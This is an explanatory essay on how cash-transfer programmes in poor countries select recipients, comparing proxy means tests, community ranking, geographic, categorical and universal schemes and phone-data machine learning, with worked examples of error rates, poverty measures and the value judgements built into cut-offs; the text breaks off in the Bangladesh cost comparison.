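# What poverty targeting shows about value trade-offs in allocation algorithms

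## How do programmes decide who is poor when incomes cannot be seen?

Poverty targeting means selecting households for a benefit because they are poor. The benefit is often cash, and the selection is usually done by a government ministry or an aid agency with a fixed budget. In rich countries, officials check an applicant's reported income against payslips and tax records, which is called a means test. Most poor countries have no such records for most of their workers, so programmes there use substitutes. Some use a formula to predict a household's living standard from its roof, belongings and number of members. Others ask villagers to rank their neighbours, or pay everybody in a poor district or in the whole country.

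A formula or ranking of this kind is an allocation algorithm, meaning any explicit rule that ranks people for a scarce benefit. Such rules now affect very large numbers of people. *A very poor means test?* (Gazeaud, 2020) reports that 149 developing countries had cash or in-kind transfer programmes, up from 72 two decades earlier. Many governments keep a social registry, a central database of households that several programmes use to choose recipients. According to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025), 62 countries had one in 2024, and these registries held data on 1.1 billion people. Brazil's alone linked 94.5 million people to more than 60 federal programmes in September 2025. Being on a registry does not guarantee a payment, however, and support is most limited in the poorest countries. The World Bank's *historic expansion in social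 protection in past decade* (2025) reports that three in four people in low-income countries have no social protection.

### Why the incomes are missing

Tax offices have income records only for people who earn enough to pay income tax. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, report that 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn less than that. They farm small plots, work by the day or run tiny businesses, and nobody files a return for them. Even a farmer willing to report a monthly income would struggle to state one, because the costs come at planting, the revenue comes at harvest, and the family eats part of the crop.

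Few countries rely on self-reported, unverified income, as India does for some programmes, because applicants can lie without penalty. Economists who study poverty therefore prefer to measure consumption per person, which is the value of what a household uses up in a period divided by the number of people in it. They measure it through detailed household surveys. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) points out that a survey typically covers only one to ten people in every hundred thousand. Regular surveys of everyone would cost too much, and households would have a reason to understate their consumption once money depended on their answers. A government can thus know fairly well how many of its people are poor, and what poor people tend to own, without knowing which households are poor.

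### The proxy means test

A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's consumption from traits that are easy to observe. It begins with a survey that has nothing to do with benefits, so that households have little reason to lie. Interviewers record each household's consumption and also its traits: floor and wall material, number of rooms, television, livestock, schooling, family size. Statisticians use these records to estimate a formula of the following form:

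*predicted log consumption = constant + (weight 1 × trait 1) + (weight 2 × trait 2) + …*

Enumerators then go door to door, often to millions of homes, and record only the traits. The programme uses the formula to turn each household's traits into a score. It pays either every household scoring below a cut-off or the lowest-scoring households until the budget runs out. Newer systems apply the same logic to phone records or satellite images instead of roofs and televisions.

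The formula uses the logarithm of consumption because differences in living standards are easier to describe as percentages than as sums of money. A weight of 0.10 on a trait means that a household with the trait is predicted to consume about 10% more than an otherwise identical household without it. A weight of 0.40 means about 50% more.

The weight given to a motorbike or any other asset comes from survey data, not an official's judgement. The usual method, ordinary least squares, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual log consumption across the surveyed households. These weights describe association, not cause. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), a World Bank handbook on these methods, describes a formula that improved once it included camels in one dry region, where subsistence farmers kept them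 to trade a few goods. Associations also vary by place. An air conditioner may indicate a prosperous household in a very hot district but reveal little in a mild one. Indonesia used a separate formula for each of about 500 districts.

People still make choices before the computer fits the formula. They decide which traits it can use. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* leaves out income as too hard to verify and ethnicity as too likely to cause political trouble. When they choose a statistical method, they also decide how much to weigh errors about poor households against errors about richer ones. Ordinary least squares penalises an error of a given percentage equally whether the household is rich or destitute. Quantile regression, an alternative that Grosh and colleagues discuss, fits the formula to the bottom of the distribution and predicts less accurately higher up.

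To test how well such formulas predict consumption, Hanna and Olken rebuilt the Indonesian one, with 82 variables, and the Peruvian one, with 72. They estimated the weights on half of the households in each national survey and tested them on the other half. The R², which is the share of the variation in consumption between households that the traits account for, was between 0.53 and 0.66. It would be 1 if every prediction were exact and 0 if the formula did no better than assigning every household the average.

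An R² near 0.5 means that the squared errors are about half as large as they would be if every household were predicted to have the average consumption, not that the formula is right about half of the households. The typical error shrinks less, to the square root of one half, or about 71% of its original size. If log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, for example, an R² of 0.5 leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.42. If these errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of households predicted to consume 100 dollars a month really consume between 65 and 153 dollars, and one in twenty falls outside the range from 44 to 230. Predictions with errors this large are useful for describing a district but rather imprecise for deciding about one family.

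The link between housing and poverty is even weaker when circumstances change quickly, because a household can lose its earner in a day while its roof and floor stay the same. Grosh and colleagues note that in many countries at least as many people are poor for a time as are poor permanently. Indonesia has run its targeting census roughly every three years since 2005. *Global Insights on Social Registries* (Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi, 2025) finds that many registries still depend on infrequent mass surveys, so a programme may be choosing this year's recipients using data that is several years old.

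### Neighbours, places and categories

Community targeting uses what people know about one another instead of a survey. J-PAL's *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia* describes a field experiment in which trained facilitators call a meeting, residents rank every household from richest to poorest, and the programme pays the poorest households until it fills the number of places the government set for that village. Elsewhere, local leaders choose recipients without a meeting. The approach is old (English parishes administered poor relief in 1834), and it needs neighbours who know each other, which is hard to expect in a large city.

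A hybrid method joins a community ranking to a formula. Residents rank first; surveyors then visit the households at the bottom of the ranking, apply a proxy means test and strike out those that score too high. Indonesia's national cash programme of the 2000s worked in a similar way, with a list from community leaders in place of the meeting. (A "hybrid means test" in the World Bank's vocabulary is something else: verified wages plus an estimate of informal earnings.)

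Geographic targeting assigns money by the estimated poverty of the area where a household lives. A programme may pay everyone in the poorest areas, or it may give those areas more places in the programme and use another method to choose households. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) names Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net and Chile Solidario among the programmes that use geographic targeting.

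Categorical targeting pays everyone in a group that officials can recognise without measuring poverty. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) gives typical examples, such as paying households with a child under five or with a member above 65 or 70. Some supporters hold that society owes support to all children or all old people, whatever their means. Others hold that families with small children are poorer than average, so age is an easy stand-in for poverty. A household survey can refute only the second claim, because the first is about what society owes.

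A universal transfer is the same payment to everyone in a country, an area or a broad category, with no test of poverty. The main administrative task is to make sure nobody collects twice. Alaska pays each citizen a yearly sum, usually between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, and Iran began a similar scheme in 2011. Hanna and Olken observe that a targeted programme becomes universal if the government raises the cut-off until everybody qualifies.

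Most programmes combine methods or avoid household tests altogether. Grosh and colleagues had information on the selection methods of 1,985 social assistance and subsidy programmes. About 40% assessed individual households, and of these 62% used a means test, 31% a proxy means test and 22% community targeting, with some overlap. Roughly one programme in eight used a proxy means test. A third of the community-based programmes in the handbook's data also used one. The method's users nonetheless include some very populous countries. In 2018 Hanna and Olken named Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines. Some countries have also changed methods. Rwanda began with classification by communities and has since moved to a national digital registry.

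### Three households and one transfer

The methods can select different households, as an invented example shows. A village has three households and a budget that covers one. The formula starts at 4.20, adds 0.40 for a solid floor and 0.35 for a motorbike, and subtracts 0.10 for each member of the household.

The widow lives alone in the brick house she built with her husband. She sewed for a living until she fell ill last month. The young couple have two small children and a house with an earth floor. Both parents are healthy, and the father finds work on building sites. The shopkeeper's family, also of four, has a tiled floor and a motorbike.

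| Household | Solid floor | Motorbike | Members | Predicted log consumption | Prediction (dollars per person a month) | Neighbours' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | yes | no | 1 | 4.50 | 90 | poorest |
| Young family | no | no | 4 | 3.80 | 45 | middle |
| Shopkeeper | yes | yes | 4 | 4.55 | 95 | richest |

The proxy means test gives the money to the young family. The widow scores almost as high as the shopkeeper because she has a good floor and the formula doesn't account for illness. Community targeting gives the money to the widow, because her neighbours know she has stopped sewing and rank her lowest. A hybrid that checks the two lowest-ranked households against a cut-off of 50 dollars excludes the widow and pays the family. A grant for households with small children also excludes her, and a universal transfer gives each household a third of the money.

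Suppose a surveyor now measures everyone's consumption, sets the poverty line at 50 dollars a month, and finds that the widow consumes 45 dollars' worth and the young family 55. The formula has then produced two mistakes. Leaving out the widow is an exclusion error, because a poor household gets nothing. Paying the family is an inclusion error, because a household that is not poor gets the transfer. Such misses are to be expected. With the spread assumed earlier, about one household in twenty consumes half of its predicted amount or less.

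Error rates depend on the denominator. The exclusion rate is the share of poor households left out, here one out of one. The inclusion rate can be either the share of non-poor households that receive benefits, here one in two, or the share of recipients that are not poor, here one in one. Studies use both definitions, so a reader who misses the difference can think that two figures for the same programme describe different programmes.

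If the widow instead consumes 60 dollars' worth, because she is spending her savings and a cousin brings food, and the young family consumes 45, then by the official measure the formula has worked and the neighbours have made both errors. Yet the neighbours may have known about the savings and the cousin, and may have ranked her as poorer because she can no longer earn and the young couple can. J-PAL reports that villagers in the Indonesian experiment ranked households headed by widows as poorer regardless of their consumption. A more accurate survey would not change such a ranking, because the villagers and the statisticians define poverty differently.

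A programme's quota is the number of households its budget allows it to pay, and it causes errors of its own. If the surveyor had drawn the line at 70 dollars, the widow and the family would both be poor in either version, and a perfect ranking would still leave one of them out. Discussions of method tend to take the quota as given. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, treat it as a choice and argue that paying more people under the same rule may do far more good than perfecting the rule.

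To explain the disagreement about purpose, we also need the term welfare weight, which is how much a rule counts a gain to one household relative to the same gain to another. If a programme values one dollar for someone living on 45 dollars as much as two dollars for someone living on 90, the weights are two to one. Maximising average log consumption implies these weights, because it makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to what a person already has.

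Rules imply such weights whether or not anyone writes them down. Even a government that could see every household's consumption perfectly would have to choose between aims. If it wanted the fewest people below the poverty line, it would pay those just under the line, who need only a little to cross it, and leave the poorest where they are. If it wanted to shrink the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the line, a dollar would count equally for everyone still below it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* shows that when information is imperfect, a policy that minimises the gap gives poorer households at least as much support as better-off ones, but minimising the number of poor people still has the problem of passing over the poorest.

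### Facts and purposes

Arguments about targeting seldom separate questions of evidence from questions of value. Grosh and colleagues report that finance and planning ministries often see the proxy means test as modern, replicable and resistant to patronage, while some communities find it opaque and some analysts reject it for its built-in errors. Researchers can count the poor households that a formula leaves out, check whether village leaders favour their relatives, and measure how much poverty falls when the same budget is spread over more people. They cannot settle, at least not in the same way, whether bad prospects should count as poverty, whether a village's idea of need should override the ministry's, or how much more a dollar matters to the very poorest.

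Many real disputes involve both facts and values. The neighbours who choose the widow predict that her savings will run out, and judge that this matters more than what she eats today. The question throughout this subject is which disagreements between methods are about facts, and so could be settled with better data, and which are about what the programme is for.

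## How many poor households do formulas miss, and what does an error rate hide?

Researchers can run a proxy means test on a household survey and check whether the households it picks are poor. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, did this with surveys from nine African countries: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. The standard formula helped filter out people who were not poor but missed many who were. Poverty-focused variants, such as quantile regression, generally did better. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* reports that the standard formula's error rates in that study averaged 72% for exclusion and 37% for inclusion.

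The 37% must be a share of recipients. If it were a share of non-poor households, the formula would have paid 37% of the non-poor and only 28% of the poor, which is worse than a lottery. The formula also selected less than half as many households as were actually poor. For every 100 poor households, it paid 28, and those 28 made up 63% of its recipients, so it had about 44 recipients for every 100 poor households.

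This happens because predictions are less spread out than actual consumption. When a formula accounts for half of the variation, few households have a predicted consumption as low as the actual consumption of the poorest families. Suppose log consumption follows a bell curve, the R² is 0.5, and 20 households in 100 are poor. Only about 12 households have a predicted consumption below the poverty line, and about eight of those are poor, so a programme that pays only those 12 has an exclusion rate of roughly 60%. If it instead uses the same predictions to pay the 20 households with the lowest predicted consumption, it reaches a little over 11 of the poor, and the exclusion rate falls to about 43%.

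Brown and colleagues also simulated how the payments would affect poverty. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, summarise the results for a poverty rate of 20% and a budget large enough to cover that many people. A well-calibrated formula reduced the number of poor people by 23%, while a uniform payment to everyone reduced it by 14.5%. About 15 of every 20 poor people stayed poor under the formula, and about 17 under the uniform payment. Premand and Schnitzer estimate that the difference would be roughly 350,000 people in a country the size of Niger, which has almost 21 million people.

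The formula's advantage is larger on the Watts index, a poverty measure that gives more weight to people further below the line. The index takes the logarithm of the ratio of the poverty line to each poor person's consumption, and averages it over the population. The formula reduced the index by 48%, compared with 22% for the uniform payment. These simulations assume no transaction costs, and Brown and colleagues found that delays in putting a formula into use make its results considerably worse. But poverty in these countries is usually well above 20%, and Premand and Schnitzer suggest that a higher, more realistic line might improve the formula's results, because formulas predict worst for the very poorest.

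### The same ranking with a larger quota

Error rates depend on how many people are poor and how many the programme pays, as well as on the quality of the ranking. Suppose a village has 100 households, 30 of them poor, and a monthly budget of 3,000 dollars. With a quota of 30, the formula reaches 15 poor households. If officials raise the quota to 50 using the same list, they reach 21. The last row of the table shows the result of paying everyone.

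| Quota | Poor households paid | Exclusion rate | Inclusion errors as share of recipients | Inclusion errors as share of non-poor | Payment per household | Total going to the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 50% | 50% | 21% | $100 | $1,500 |
| 50 | 21 | 30% | 58% | 41% | $60 | $1,260 |
| 100 | 30 | 0% | 70% | 100% | $30 | $900 |

When the quota rose from 30 to 50, the programme's exclusion error fell, but a larger share of its recipients were not poor. Six more poor households now receive a payment, but the 15 poor households already in the programme each lose 40% of theirs, and 240 dollars a month moves from poor households to others.

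The poverty rate also affects the inclusion error rate. Premand and Schnitzer imagine a programme that pays 20% of the population, chosen by lottery. If 20% of people are poor, 80% of the recipients are inclusion errors. If 40% are poor, the figure drops to 60%, although the programme still chooses at random.

A small quota also sets a minimum exclusion rate. *Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the World Bank handbook by Grosh and colleagues, cites data from three African countries whose social assistance covered far fewer people than were poor. In Ethiopia 34% of people were poor and 8% were covered, in Kenya 34% and 6%, and in Tanzania 47% and 13%. Even perfect selection would have left out at least 76% of poor people in Ethiopia, 82% in Kenya and 72% in Tanzania.

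With a budget this tight, every non-poor recipient takes a place that a poor household could have had, so preventing inclusion errors also helps prevent exclusion errors. That link weakens once the budget can cover all the poor as well as the non-poor households included by mistake. Removing a non-poor recipient then saves money but doesn't bring in a poor household that the survey missed.

### Forty-two schemes

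Brown and colleagues simulated a formula, whereas Kidd and Athias (2020), in *Hit and Miss*, used national household surveys to see who receives money from real programmes. They examined 42 schemes and registries, four of them universal, in 25 low- and middle-income countries. To deal with the quota problem, they matched the target group to the size of each programme. If a scheme pays 16% of families with children, for example, they checked how many of the poorest 16% of those families it reaches. Each family in the target group that misses out then corresponds to one better-off family that gets in, so the exclusion rate equals the inclusion rate (the share of recipients outside the target group).

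Among 29 schemes and registries that covered less than a quarter of their intended category, exclusion rates ran from 44% in Brazil's Bolsa Família, which relies on declared income, to 97% in a Rwandan public works programme with community selection. Only six of the 29 reached more than half of their target group. The average exclusion rate was 60% across the 19 that used a proxy means test, a group that also includes a few larger schemes. All four universal schemes had rates below 10%. Kidd and Athias call the results "a mass failure of poverty targeting".

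They also found that exclusion falls steeply as coverage rises, with a correlation of −0.80. Some of this fall would occur even if families were chosen by lottery. A lottery that pays 16% of families reaches, on average, 16% of any group, so it misses 84% of the poorest 16%, while a lottery that pays 45% misses 55% of the poorest 45%. The next table compares six of the proxy means tests with a lottery of the same size. Its last two columns follow from the coverage and exclusion rates that Kidd and Athias report.

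| Scheme | Coverage | Exclusion rate | Exclusion under a lottery | Share of the lottery's errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | 45% | 29% | 55% | 47% |
| India, Below Poverty Line registry | 36% | 54% | 64% | 16% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 20% | 69% | 80% | 14% |
| Mexico, Prospera | 18% | 54% | 82% | 34% |
| Peru, Juntos | 16% | 46% | 84% | 45% |
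| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% | none |

Uruguay's exclusion rate is far lower than Peru's, yet the two formulas beat a lottery by about the same margin. Mexico and India have the same exclusion rate, but Mexico's selection is much better given how many households it includes. Guatemala's selection does no better than chance on any measure.

Kidd and Athias score universal schemes differently, against everyone in the category, and count no inclusion errors as long as recipients meet the age or other rule. Mongolia's child grant covers 98% of children, so its exclusion rate is about 2%. That figure shows how well the scheme delivers money to people entitled to it. It can't be compared with Peru's 46% to judge how well each scheme identifies the poor, because Mongolia's doesn't select recipients by poverty. The figures are still useful to a poor family that wants to know its chance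 of getting anything, but the family would also need to know the size of the payment, which exclusion rates don't measure.

Some errors in a running programme don't come from its formula. Kidd and Athias report that the targeting survey reached 85% of households in Pakistan and 40% in Indonesia. They think corruption probably made India's registry worse, and they show that families can change places in the ranking within a year or two. To isolate the formula's errors, they cite simulations for six countries that assume officials carry out the test perfectly. The test still misses around half of the poorest 20% and around 60% of the poorest 10%. The figure for the poorest 20% is close to the 43% in the bell-curve example, so high exclusion at low coverage is roughly what we should expect from an R² of 0.5.

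### The World Bank's reply

In the World Bank handbook, Grosh and colleagues respond directly to Kidd and Athias. In the section *Recent ASPIRE Survey–Based Evidence of Targeting Outcomes*, they describe exclusion errors as "an important but incomplete view of targeting outcomes". Using surveys from 70 countries, they examine who receives benefits at every level of income, how large the benefits are, and how far they reduce the total shortfall below the poverty line. They report that some form of social assistance reaches 36% of people in these countries and 54% of the poorest fifth, but only 17% of the poorest fifth in low-income countries. They conclude that giving the poor a greater share of the benefits usually reduces poverty more cost-effectively than expanding coverage broadly.

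Kidd and Athias object to judging a programme by the share of its recipients who are poor, because a programme can score well on that measure and still miss the poorest households. For example, a programme that pays 5% of households could have 80% of its recipients in the poorest 40% of the population and still miss every household in the poorest 5%.

The reply has its own weakness, because the World Bank's survey data combine programmes into broad types, such as all unconditional cash transfers, and do not link results to the selection method. The data can show that social assistance as a whole favours the poor, but not that proxy means tests work better than Kidd and Athias found.

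Both sides find that most of the poorest people in low-income countries get nothing, so they disagree less about facts than their tone suggests. Kidd and Athias treat the budget as something governments should raise, and say that universal schemes cost more. Grosh and colleagues ask how to get the most out of a given budget, though they too write that targeting cannot make up for "gross insufficiency of funding". Error rates are not evidence of whether a government would find more money for a universal scheme, which is a factual question about politics.

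### The value judgement in a cut-off

Officials who set a cut-off have to decide how sure they need to be that a household is poor before they pay it. Let *p* be the probability that a household with a given score is poor. Let *c_E* be the cost they assign to leaving out a poor household, and *c_I* the cost they assign to paying a non-poor one. If they pay, they risk an inclusion error, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_I*. If they refuse, they risk an exclusion error, with an expected cost of *p* × *c_E*. Paying is better when

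(1 − *p*) × *c_I* < *p* × *c_E*, which rearranges to *p* > *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_E*).

Suppose a ministry considers it three times as bad to leave out a poor household as to pay a non-poor one. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. A household with a 30% chance of being poor should get the money, because paying has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If the ministry considers the errors equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the same household gets nothing.

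The simplest rule is to pay every household whose predicted consumption is below the poverty line. If the formula's errors are symmetric, a household predicted to be exactly on the line has a 50% chance of being poor, so this rule treats missing a poor household and paying one that isn't poor as equally bad, whether or not anyone intended that. If a ministry considers missing a poor household three times as bad, then with a line of 50 dollars a month and the typical prediction error assumed in the previous section, it should pay every household predicted to consume less than about 66 dollars.

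In the bell-curve population with 20 poor households in 100, this change raises the number of recipients from about 12 to about 30. The exclusion rate falls from roughly 60% to under 30%, but slightly more than half of the recipients are now non-poor. Statisticians can estimate *p* from a survey, but the three-to-one ratio must come from another source.

The ratio affects how far down the list the payments go, but not the order of the list. In a programme with a fixed quota, the budget determines where the payments stop. If the last household to get a payment has a 20% chance of being poor, the cutoff is the same as a four-to-one ratio would give, even if officials only discussed money.

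### Just under the line, or destitute

The derivation gives every exclusion error the same weight, as do ordinary error rates. If the poverty line is 50 dollars, excluding a household that consumes 49 counts as much as excluding one that consumes 15. Excluding a household at 51 doesn't count at all, although it is hardly better off than the one at 49. *Measurement and Interpretation* gives the example of a programme for the poorest 20%, where confusing someone at the 19th centile with someone at the 21st adds as much to the error rate as confusing someone at the 5th with someone at the 60th. Formulas make the first kind of mistake much more often, so a high error rate may consist largely of mistakes that matter little, but it may also hide a few that matter a great deal.

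Economists often use a family of measures named after Foster, Greer and Thorbecke instead. For each poor person, take the shortfall below the poverty line as a fraction of the line, and raise it to a power α. Everyone else counts as zero. The measure is the average over the whole population:

*P_α* = (1/*N*) × Σ ((*z* − *y_i*) / *z*)^α, summed over the poor,

where *N* is the number of people, *z* is the line and *y_i* is what person *i* consumes. With α = 0 every poor person counts as one, and the measure is the poverty rate, or headcount. With α = 1 it is the poverty gap. With α = 2 it is the squared poverty gap, in which large shortfalls count disproportionately.

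Suppose the poverty line is 50 dollars and a programme has 10 dollars to give. Giving it to someone who has 45 dollars reduces the number of poor people by one, the total shortfall by 5 dollars and the sum of squared shortfalls by 25. Giving it to someone who has 20 dollars leaves the number of poor people unchanged, but reduces the total shortfall by 10 dollars and the sum of squared shortfalls by 500 (from 900 to 400).

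These measures can also disagree about how widely to spread a budget. Suppose each of the 30 poor households in the village falls 100 dollars a month short of the line. Under a quota of 30, 15 of them receive 100 dollars each and reach the line. Under a quota of 50, 21 of them receive 60 dollars each.

| What remains after the payments | Quota of 30 | Quota of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households that get nothing | 15 | 9 |
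| Households still below the line | 15 | 30 |
| Total shortfall | $1,500 | $1,740 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 150,000 | 123,600 |

The smaller quota does better on the headcount and the poverty gap, while the larger one does better on the exclusion rate and the squared gap. The example already specifies who is poor and who gets what, so more data could not settle the choice.

Grosh and colleagues recommend using at least the poverty gap, not just the headcount. They acknowledge that such measures tolerate some exclusion, because a programme can miss a few poor households and still improve the total by giving enough extra to poorer ones. In human rights arguments, eliminating exclusion matters much more, and a larger payment to one destitute family does not make up for leaving out another. Squaring the gap can give the poorest much more weight, but the measure is still a sum, so one family's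 gain can always offset another's loss.

### From predictions to payments

Most attempts to reduce errors have tried to improve the prediction, lately with machine learning and phone data. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* takes the predictions as given and studies how to turn them into payments. In its model, a planner has an estimate of each household's income and a standard error showing how imprecise that estimate is. The planner divides a fixed budget to minimize the average squared distance between incomes after the transfer and the poverty line. If incomes were known exactly, the best plan would raise the poorest household to the level of the next poorest, then raise both together, and so on until the money ran out.

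The usual approach, called a plug-in rule, follows this plan as if the predictions were exact. The paper proves that the plug-in rule is inadmissible, meaning that another rule with the same budget does at least as well on average for all true incomes within a bounded range, and better for some. The plug-in rule gives the most money to the households with the largest predicted shortfalls, and some of these are households whose incomes happen to be predicted too low.

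The proposed alternative, an empirical Bayes rule, uses the estimates for all households to work out how common each income level is, then corrects each household's predicted shortfall accordingly. Less precise estimates tend to get larger corrections, so two households with the same predicted income can receive different amounts.

In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, both rules used the same predictions from an ordinary proxy means test. With the same budget, the empirical Bayes rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the other rule, because it trimmed the largest payments and spread the money over more households. Its advantage was much smaller when measured by the average poverty gap, which it reduced by the same amount with 6.7% less spending. The first gain is larger because a poor person counts as reached however small the payment.

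The paper also compares each rule with a planner who knows everyone's consumption. The plug-in rule with ordinary predictions achieved 14.6% of the improvement possible for this planner. Replacing the predictions with those of XGBoost, a flexible machine-learning method, raised the figure to 20.7%. Keeping the ordinary predictions and changing the allocation rule instead raised it to 24.5%. In these simulations, changing the rule therefore helped more than improving the predictions, although it still left about three-quarters of the possible improvement unachieved.

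The squared distance also contains a value judgement, because it penalises payments that lift a household above the line, in addition to the money those payments use up. The paper therefore tests a second objective that counts only the remaining shortfalls. The two versions of the rule perform almost identically in seven of the nine countries, but in Ethiopia and Mali the version with the penalty leaves part of the budget unspent, while the other pays that money out.

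## Does machine learning remove the trade-offs?

The XGBoost model in those simulations used the same survey answers as an ordinary proxy means test. Phone records are a different kind of data, which phone companies already hold for millions of people. A programme can use them to score those people without sending anyone door to door. This is most useful in an emergency, when a government has no time to survey households.

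### From call records to a ranking

Researchers first survey several hundred to several thousand phone users to measure each person's living standard, usually by consumption or an index of belongings. In machine learning, known answers like these are called labels. The researchers then match each respondent's phone number to the phone company's metadata, which shows when each call took place, how long it lasted, which number was at the other end and which cell tower carried it. Some companies also supply records of text messages, internet use, credit top-ups and mobile payments. The metadata does not include what anybody said.

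Software condenses these records into about one or two thousand features per subscriber, such as the number of different contacts, the share of calls at night, or the distance between the towers a person uses. A model then learns which features go with which labels. Researchers usually use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. One tree might lower the prediction for people who rarely use mobile data, and the next might correct that for people in the capital. The researchers test the model on respondents left out of training, then use it to score and rank subscribers who weren't interviewed.

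### Togo's Novissi programme

The first large programme to work this way was Novissi, an emergency cash scheme that Togo's government launched in April 2020. At first it paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, identifying them by the occupations listed on the voter roll. Reaching the rural poor was harder, because Togo had no social registry and its last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth.

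*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) describes the system that Aiken, Bellue and colleagues designed for the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. A satellite-based wealth map identified the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. A model using phone data then ranked subscribers within those cantons, and the programme had money for about 60,000 people.

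The researchers evaluated the ranking with a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers. They simulated paying 29% of them, the share the budget could cover, and counted the poorest 29% as poor. Precision (the share of recipients who are poor) therefore equals recall (the share of poor people who are recipients), so one figure gives both for each method. They also simulated a national programme, using an earlier household survey that had measured consumption.

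| Method | Poor people reached, rural programme | Poor people reached, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 39% | 45% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 22% | 24% |
| The poorest occupations | 41% | 52% |
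| Full proxy means test | no data | 63% |
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |

In the rural programme, the phone model had an exclusion error of 53%, against 61% and 67% for the two geographic rules. In the national simulation, its lead nearly disappeared, and paying agricultural workers did slightly better. A full proxy means test would have cut the exclusion error to 37%, but Togo didn't have the registry needed to run one.

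The phone model gains less nationally because much of what it detects is where people live. Its national predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with consumption, and a version that used only the locations of calls reached 0.42. Geographic rules capture part of the same information without phone data. Within a group of uniformly poor cantons, those rules can do little to distinguish between people, and the other phone features become more useful.

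The rural figures rely on estimated consumption, though, because a phone interview was too short to measure it. The researchers used a proxy means test both to train the model and to decide who counted as poor. That formula accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and one they fitted to rural households alone accounted for only 17%. The 47% therefore measures the model's agreement with another imperfect formula, and the share of the people with the lowest consumption that the model found is unknown.

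The 53% also covers only the ranking. To be paid, a person had to have a voter card, a recently used SIM card and access to a phone, hear of the programme, and register. About 40% of eligible voters tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these steps were independent of one another and of poverty, then out of 100 poor voters, 40 would have tried to register, 29 would have succeeded, and the model would have selected about 14. A model as accurate as the full proxy means test would have selected 18. Doubling the number who tried to register would have raised the total from 14 to 27, if the government had found the money to pay them.

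These models also go out of date. When the Togo model or its phone data were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, almost as much as the model had gained over geographic targeting.

### Later tests in other countries

Togo was a favourable case for phone-based prediction. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same analysis for Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, measured by an index of belongings, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The Afghan sample came from rural households in one province and the Malawian one from five cities, while the other two samples were national. When the researchers restricted the national samples to rural people, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. Phone models thus predict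 less well in populations whose members are more alike, though they sometimes beat geographic rules by more there.

The four-country study also found that accuracy improves quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 survey respondents and slowly after that, so a programme doesn't need a very large survey. Calls and texts alone predict almost as well as all the phone data.

Adding phone data to survey data has had mixed results. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test on an Afghan programme for the very poorest in which the two together did better than either alone. In Bangladesh, combining them generally brought no improvement.

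### Three methods in Bangladesh

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) is the first study to compare phone data directly with both a proxy means test and community targeting. The team worked with GiveDirectly and the government in Cox's Bazar, a southern district of Bangladesh that hosts many Rohingya refugees. They listed 106,000 households in 201 villages and measured the consumption of 5,006 of them. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, 12 to 25 residents met to identify the poorest fifth. The country's four phone companies supplied records for households that consented, and the team turned these records into 1,578 features. GiveDirectly paid 22,000 households about 300 dollars each.

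The researchers trained the phone model and the proxy means test on three-quarters of the surveyed households, tested all the methods on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The goal was to find the 21% of households with the lowest consumption.

| Method | Poor households reached | Rank correlation with consumption | Cost of screening one more household | Welfare gain, as share of the gain from perfect targeting |
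|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 0.65 | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | 0.23 | about zero | 45.1% |
| Community targeting | 26% | 0.15 | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | 0.00 | – | 32.6% |

The proxy means test in the table also came from a machine-learning method, LASSO, which shrinks the weights of uninformative traits towards zero. With the same survey answers, ordinary least squares reached 51% of poor households, and a random forest, a more flexible method, reached 48%. The data mattered more than the method in this case. Forty-five facts about a household's home, members and belongings predicted its consumption far better than 1,578 facts about its phone use.

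Community targeting does badly here partly because the meetings had to find households of low "socio-economic status", not low consumption.

### When the cheaper ranking is the better buy

The last column of the table takes account of cost. For each method, the researchers subtracted the screening costs from a budget of about 5 million dollars, divided the rest equally among the selected households, and added up the resulting gains in welfare. They valued a household's consumption *c* as

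*U* = *c*^(1 − σ) / (1 − σ), with σ = 3.

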